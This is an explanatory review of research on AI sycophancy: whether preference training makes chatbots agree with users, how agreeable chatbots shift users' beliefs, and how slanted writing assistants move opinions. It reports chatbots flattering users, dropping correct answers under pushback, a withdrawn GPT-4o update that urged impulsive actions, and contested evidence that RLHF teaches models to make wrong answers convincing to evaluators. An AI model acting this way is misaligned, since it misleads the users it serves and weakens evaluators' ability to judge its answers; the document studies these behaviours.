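| Information | Number of supporting facts | Word count, fluency and stated confidence |

The versions would also have to match in other features of style, such as flattery. Before the main experiment, a separate group of readers would rate how readable, confident and informative each version seemed, and software would time their reading. This check is essential because awkward sentences may make a writer sound unsure even when the stated confidence is the same. If they do, the researchers would have to rewrite those sentences or accept that fluency works partly by suggesting competence.

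Participants would then estimate the probability that each answer is correct. If fluent wording raised their estimates equally for right and wrong answers, it would be making people believe the answers more than the content justifies. If it raised their estimates only for right answers, it would be helping people understand good explanations.

If the effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having each person rate both smooth and awkward answers would require fewer participants, but it could exaggerate the effect, because fluency tends to matter more when people can compare easy text with hard text. Some participants should therefore see only one style. If the effect occurs only when people can compare styles, it would matter more in search results, where AI text appears beside human writing,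 than in a long chat, where people rarely see an awkward answer.

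## Does training on human approval make chatbots agree with their users?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training could make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with, validates or flatters users more than the facts justify. The evidence that chatbots behave this way is much stronger than the evidence that training on human approval causes it.

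### How the training works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but is not yet good at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows, in three steps. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

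The Bradley–Terry formula is a common way to link scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. We can also use the formula to calculate the gap in scores from raters' choices. If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 55% of the time, the agreeing answer's score must be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

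Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit because it maximises reward instead of copying the raters' 55–45 split. To limit this, training subtracts a penalty from the average reward when the model departs from the original. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved. With a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/0.1), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Agreeing earns 0.20 more reward than disagreeing, so the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e^(0.20/0.1), about 7.4. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree about 88% of the time.

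The result depends heavily on the weight of the penalty and on how often the model originally agreed. With a weight of 1, the same model would agree only 55% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all answers that agree with the user have one score and all answers that correct the user have another. It also assumes that raters' choices fit the formula, that the reward model has learned those choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimal policy. Real training only approximates these conditions.

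Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, how often raters prefer agreement does not determine whether training increases it. With ten equally likely corrections, for example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer to nine of them by 60% to 40%, but prefer the tenth correction, an unusually good one, by 98% to 2%. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the corrections would have a slightly higher average score, so weak training would make the model agree less.

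Shapira and colleagues also measured whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken view or answers that correct it. They generated 64 answers of each kind for every question that included such a view. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on the same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the questions.

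### The original evidence

The best-known evidence that RLHF makes chatbots agree with their users comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged a poem or argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. When users challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

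Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, to see which features raters favoured. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic.

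The results for training were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often and were less influenced by the answers users suggested. During its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and give more biased feedback. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

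The reward model was also tested on answers to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer. For the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

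*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human preferences with a method that separates justified from unjustified agreement. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

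The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general preference for agreement is weak. However, the worked example shows that training can greatly amplify a weak preference, and they did not train any models on these data to test whether it does.

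### Before and after preference training

A few developers publish the versions of their models saved after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on three such models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training.

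| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after a rebuttal | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before this training. On the advice test, for example, the base models scored between 41% and 53%.

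Blank, Ying and colleagues found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. In Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly.

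The two studies' results for OLMo 3 may differ because they challenged the model in different ways. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to detailed arguments and citations. OLMo 3 already gave in to most of these before preference training, so there was less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues also retrained OLMo 3 and found that preference training can create sycophancy or nearly remove it, which is better evidence about cause. In about half of the model's original preference data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate was 0.6%.

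But no human had chosen those answers, and the preferred ones agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When challenged, the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo 3 apparently learned this difference from answers that looked ordinary. This mechanism differs from raters rewarding agreement.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, as in "I think the answer is B". However, base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every later version gave up correct answers after such an objection more often than its base model did. Preference training was not consistently responsible for this increase, since it lowered the rate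 in Tülu 3 and raised it in OLMo 2.

This distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF made no difference. That study measured the first behaviour, while studies that attributed agreement to later training often measured the second.

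These comparisons can't settle whether training on human approval causes sycophancy. The preference labels for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or from a rule based on which model wrote the answer. Sycophancy that appears before preference training could still come from human approval. As Yang and colleagues point out, much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning was written by commercial models that had already gone through preference training. The models in the main comparisons were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

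### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

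OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it scored well on other tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The case fits the theory that rewarding approval produces sycophancy, and the favourable user trial suggests that people may approve of a sycophantic model at first. But the case is weak evidence about cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

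### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Training on approval could also make a model's errors harder for the people who judge it to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. They did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

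RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes raised evaluators' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In the programming test, it rose by 18.3 percentage points, although the reward there came from two simple software tests rather than a model of human ratings.

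In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. For instance, about 35% of the programming prompts were cut short before they reached the model. Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and reran the passage experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer Llama model. They found no evidence that the model learned to mislead, and training appeared to improve its accuracy greatly.

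The rerun also changed the model, so it was not an exact repeat, and it did not cover the other two experiments. The claim that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing is therefore contested, and the bugs are a good reason to give the original numbers little weight. However, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF"*, in the version on the forum LessWrong, accepts the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

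### Other causes of agreement

Some apparent deference comes from the way language models process text. Yao and colleagues found that writing "One of the listed options is B" made a model more likely to answer B. This had at least half the effect of telling the model that a professor had said the answer was B. Because base models show the same pattern, it probably comes from learning to predict text, where a recent word is often relevant to what follows.

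Instruction following is another possible cause, since supervised fine-tuning trains models to do what users ask. In Yao and colleagues' study, when a user replied with a different answer, most of the later models abandoned answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. The researchers interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would switch less often when it was more certain. Qwen2.5 did switch much less often when it was more certain, so training a model to follow instructions doesn't always have this result.

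Approval from an AI judge can also make a chatbot agree more with its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that favoured values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had selected 20 values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, whereas some randomly chosen values increased it and others reduced it.

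How often a chatbot agrees also depends on the user's phrasing and background. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the overall rate by 7.0 percentage points.

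### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Without a profile, those 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as older models such as GPT-4o, and companies have since released newer ones. The profile raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not measure how often models agree inappropriately in everyday use.

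These differences are large enough that a result for one chatbot may not apply to another. Conlon and Schwardmann have compared 102 further models. Some models almost never showed sycophancy on this test, so a chatbot can evidently be capable without being sycophantic.

The claim that chatbots are sycophantic is independently replicated. Several other teams have found the behaviour in many other models, using different tests.

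The claim that RLHF is the cause of sycophancy is contested. Preference training increased sycophancy in some models and reduced it in others, and few of the experiments used human raters' choices. Blank and colleagues' label-swap experiment gives good support to the narrower claim that preference training can cause sycophancy, but it is a single study and its labels did not come from people.

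## Does an agreeable chatbot change its user's beliefs?

Several experiments have found evidence that a chatbot that agrees too readily can make its users more confident in wrong views. But the study that covered the widest range of decisions found that an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, even though it mostly took their side. Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they compared the chatbot with.

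### Agreement compared with criticism

The best-known experiments are about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

In the experiments on imagined conflicts, participants imagined having written a post whose author Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the live experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

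Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between the group that received agreement and the group that received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
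| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly affected these two ratings. Agreement also affected people's messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received agreement, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

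The live experiment is the best guide to real conversations. Large effects are unsurprising in the imagined conflicts, because people knew only what was in the post and had just read a verdict on the question they were about to answer.

None of the three experiments had a neutral AI or a group that received no reply, so the 1.04-point difference could mean that agreement made people surer they were right, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that talked to no one about the conflict would have avoided that problem.

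### Agreement compared with an unrelated chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with a version that questioned those views, and some with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats instead.

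Iyer (2025) gives the main results in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The validating chatbot raised attitude extremity, which is how far a person's view lies from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

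Rathje and colleagues then tested whether people responded to the validation or to the information that came with it. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, the two groups did not differ in how extreme their attitudes were, though validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So a sycophantic chatbot seems to change political attitudes much as an openly persuasive one does, by supplying information for one side.

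### Evidence that fits the user's guess

A chatbot can also favour a user's view without praising it, by choosing examples that support it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess that each number is two more than the last and test that guess with sequences that fit it, such as 8-10-12.

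In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. A sequence such as 2-8-14 can show that the guess is too narrow, but 8-10-12 can't, because it fits both the guess and the true rule. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1, which supplied the new sequences. After each sequence, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

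| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| AI's own choice, no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore does not seem to be what kept people from finding the rule.

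The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. People shown sequences that fitted their guess did not make significantly fewer discoveries than people shown sequences that contradicted it. People using the ordinary chatbot made significantly fewer discoveries than those using the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences was clear and much larger, but that comparison was exploratory. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the group whose sequences fitted their guess).

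The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Wason's participants mostly chose confirming sequences on their own, so people working alone might have done just as badly. It shows that an ordinary chatbot can help much less than it could, but not that people would be better off without one.

### Ordinary advice compared with no advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested what happens when people consult a chatbot instead of deciding alone. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on values or preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The set came from earlier research by another team, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick problems that suited a particular conclusion.

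Participants read each problem and said which way they were leaning. For each problem, they were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk to a chatbot first for two and a half to four minutes. In some conversations, the chatbot's instructions were meant to reproduce the usual style of products such as ChatGPT. In others, it was also told to make participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Every participant experienced all three conditions. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

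The ordinary chatbot tended to agree with participants and flatter them, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions were closer together after talking to it. Without a conversation, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation reduced that gap by 0.22 (interval about 0.15 to 0.28), and both sides moved by about the same amount.

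The most likely reason is that people learned something. More than a third of the considerations went against their leaning, and some of these were probably new to them. For problems with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Opposite sides also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts, though this is only a correlation.

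Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence. When the chatbot had instructions to build confidence, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no conversation. That difference was not significant, and the data rule out an average widening of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. Sycophancy pushes people towards their original leaning, but in this experiment only enough to cancel the convergence.

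The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the problems offered only two options. If nearly everyone chooses the option they lean towards, a conversation that only makes people's choices more erratic will narrow the gap between the two sides. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices on those three problems with ratings of certainty, the gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations.

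However, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems. In ten of these, the change was significant at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce one or two such results. The only comparable widening was in a problem about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral problems did not differ significantly from the rest.

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. Of these experts, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive the two sides further apart, and only 10.0% expected the sides to converge as much as they did. The experts had just answered a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have encouraged them to predict harm. Even so, the forecasts make it hard to argue that anyone would have expected sycophancy to be harmless on these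 problems.

The experiment's ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about 74% of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, and the version instructed to build confidence was more sycophantic than all of them. The models came from 17 companies and included Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Each received the same 60 opening messages, one per leaning for each problem, and on average every model raised more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. Sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024. This comparison covers only first replies to decision problems, so the models might rank differently in a long conversation about someone's marriage.

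The finding that ordinary AI advice brings opposite sides closer together comes from a single study.

### How the comparison changes the headline

The same results can support opposite headlines, depending on which groups are compared. Suppose an experiment measures how sure people are of their original opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 60 with no conversation, 55 after talking to an ordinary AI, 61 after a flattering AI and 45 after a critical one.

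| AI tested | Compared with | Difference | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering (61) | Critical (45) | +16 | Sycophantic AI entrenches opinions |
| Flattering (61) | No conversation (60) | +1 | Sycophantic AI has little effect |
| Ordinary (55) | Critical (45) | +10 | Ordinary AI entrenches opinions |
| Ordinary (55) | No conversation (60) | −5 | Ordinary AI opens minds |

All four differences are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A company choosing between two designs needs to compare one AI with another, while someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for advice needs to compare an ordinary AI with no AI.

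Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot made users' views more extreme by 2.7 points compared with a chat about pets. If they had compared it only with the disagreeable chatbot, the difference would have been about 5 points, but nearly half of that would have come from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate.

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The team included Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who led the experiments on conflicts. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. The neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People with the agreeable AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more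 certain than people with the neutral one.

In another experiment, with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with an agreeable AI blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked with a neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, and people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else. But the results suggest that a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from their comparison AI criticizing participants.

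The agreeable AI did have other effects compared with the neutral one. After three weeks, people who used it rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. Both results come from a single study.

### What the comparison doesn't explain

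Rathje's agreeable chatbot made attitudes more extreme than an unrelated chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot, however, did not push people further apart than no chat did. Both studies had a suitable control group, so a poor control does not explain the difference.

The instructions may have differed in strength. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study devoted almost a quarter of its considerations to the other side. The subject probably matters too, because gun control and abortion are tied to people's political identity. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm on such topics.

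Personal conflicts differ in another way, because the AI has only the user's account. A chatbot can do the arithmetic on a tax bill and correct a user's mistake, but it can't check what happened in a user's argument with their sister. It may therefore offer less to offset its agreement, although no experiment has tested this directly.

The conclusion can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision, even though they had moved away from their original leaning. Researchers who measured only confidence might have concluded that the chatbot had entrenched the participants' views.

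People end up surer of their own view after talking to an AI that agrees with them than after talking to one that disagrees. This finding has been independently replicated. Cheng's, Rathje's and Batista's teams share no authors, and each found it with a different task. It is contested whether an AI instructed to agree makes people's views more extreme than no relevant conversation would. Rathje found this effect for political attitudes, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not find it for decisions. The effect has also been tested for ordinary chatbots and not found.

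Findings also conflict on whether agreeable chatbots raise people's opinions of themselves. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between their agreeable and neutral groups on a similar measure after three weeks.

### How agreement could feed on itself

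Most of these conversations lasted only minutes. Two theoretical papers consider long conversations, and both show that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief. After seeing evidence *d*, a person's belief in a hypothesis *h* should be proportional to their earlier belief multiplied by the probability of seeing *d* if *h* were true:

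p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Batista and Griffiths imagine a user who tells a chatbot their current guess. The chatbot responds with the kind of evidence that would exist if the guess were right, and the user mistakes this for a fair sample of the world, so each reply makes them more confident in the guess. If users state each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, the average belief across all users does not change, even though some become confident in the truth and others in an error.

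*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, she states one of the claims, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever best supports the claim she just made, even if it has to invent something. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

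Each reply multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. Being 99% sure of the false claim requires odds of 99 to 1, so the user must hear 12 more replies for it than against it (1.5¹² is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in about half of conversations, because the chatbot reinforces whichever claim the user happens to favour early on.

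Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten caused significantly more of these spirals than an impartial one. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which true facts to report. When the user states the false claim, a chatbot choosing between two true facts can support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6², the chance that at least one of the facts favors the claim), compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals but did not end them.

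These simulations show that spirals can happen even when the user is rational, but not how often they happen to real people. The simulated user has no other source of information and never checks a claim. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a more reassuring model, in which users who correctly anticipate sycophancy discount it, so on average it does not polarize them. Their experiment offers some support for this, because opposing sides converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

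The two models are compatible because one describes the average user and the other describes rare extremes. Most people could become slightly more moderate while a few became certain of something false, and an experiment with 1,500 people and four-minute conversations could easily miss those few. No experiment has tested the claim about spirals on people over long conversations, so none of the five labels fits it. Clinical reports of delusions among chatbot users are a different kind of evidence.

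### Do users want agreement?

If people prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to keep building them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the live experiment, participants were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the agreeable AI. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, and saw only the disagreeable ones as biased. But few people enjoy being told they are wrong, so these results don't show that people prefer agreeable chatbots to balanced ones.

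Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which they most wanted to continue with. The agreeable AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

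People do not seem to want more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance. These differences are tiny, but a real preference for extra flattery should have shown up in a study with about 10,000 conversations.

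Flattery can also reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to match the user's. When the chatbot changed its position, people trusted it more if its tone was neutral but less if it was complimentary, perhaps because the compliments made the agreement look insincere. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, found that participants trusted a model less after it agreed with factual errors, while trust rose in the control group.

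These results suggest that people like a chatbot to agree with them on personal matters, where they can't check whether it is right, and dislike agreement that is obvious or factually wrong. Independent studies have replicated the preference for an agreeable AI over a critical one, but only one study has found a preference for an agreeable AI over a neutral one. The claim that people want chatbots to be more sycophantic than they already are is "tested and not found", at least for the kinds of decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied.

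## Do biased writing assistants and advisers shift their users' judgements?

AI can influence people while they use it for something else, such as drafting a post or sorting images, when they have less reason to be on guard than with a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate. Some of the best-known experiments on this use writing assistants whose suggestions favour one side of an issue. Users may accept a slanted suggestion just to save effort, so a change in what they write does not prove that they changed their minds, and experiments have to measure both.

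### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, much as email programs do. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

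Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants who used a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side, and the average opinion in their posts moved by 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted attitudes by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Both shifts were less than half the size of the shift in the posts.

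Convenience explains some of that difference. In their posts, people who finished in under 160 seconds moved about twice as far towards the assistant's opinion as those who spent four to six minutes, although the slower writers still moved. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

The two assistants moved attitudes in opposite directions, which only the slant can explain. Comparing either group with the control group mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of using AI, because the control group had no assistant. Demand effects seem unlikely, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. More than half of the participants who disagreed with the assistant still thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

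Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made this assistant extreme. GPT-3 tended to agree with writers who had argued strongly for an opinion, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the intended side. After that, 86% of its full-sentence suggestions took that side. The experiment shows what a slanted assistant could do and was not meant to measure the influence of ordinary ones.

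### The same finding on new topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Four of its six authors also worked on the 2023 study.

Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The attitudes of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than the attitudes of those who wrote unaided. This difference is about an eighth of the scale's range. It is at least as large as the average effect of an openly persuasive conversation in the large British study, though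 that average covers hundreds of issues and this experiment covered only one.

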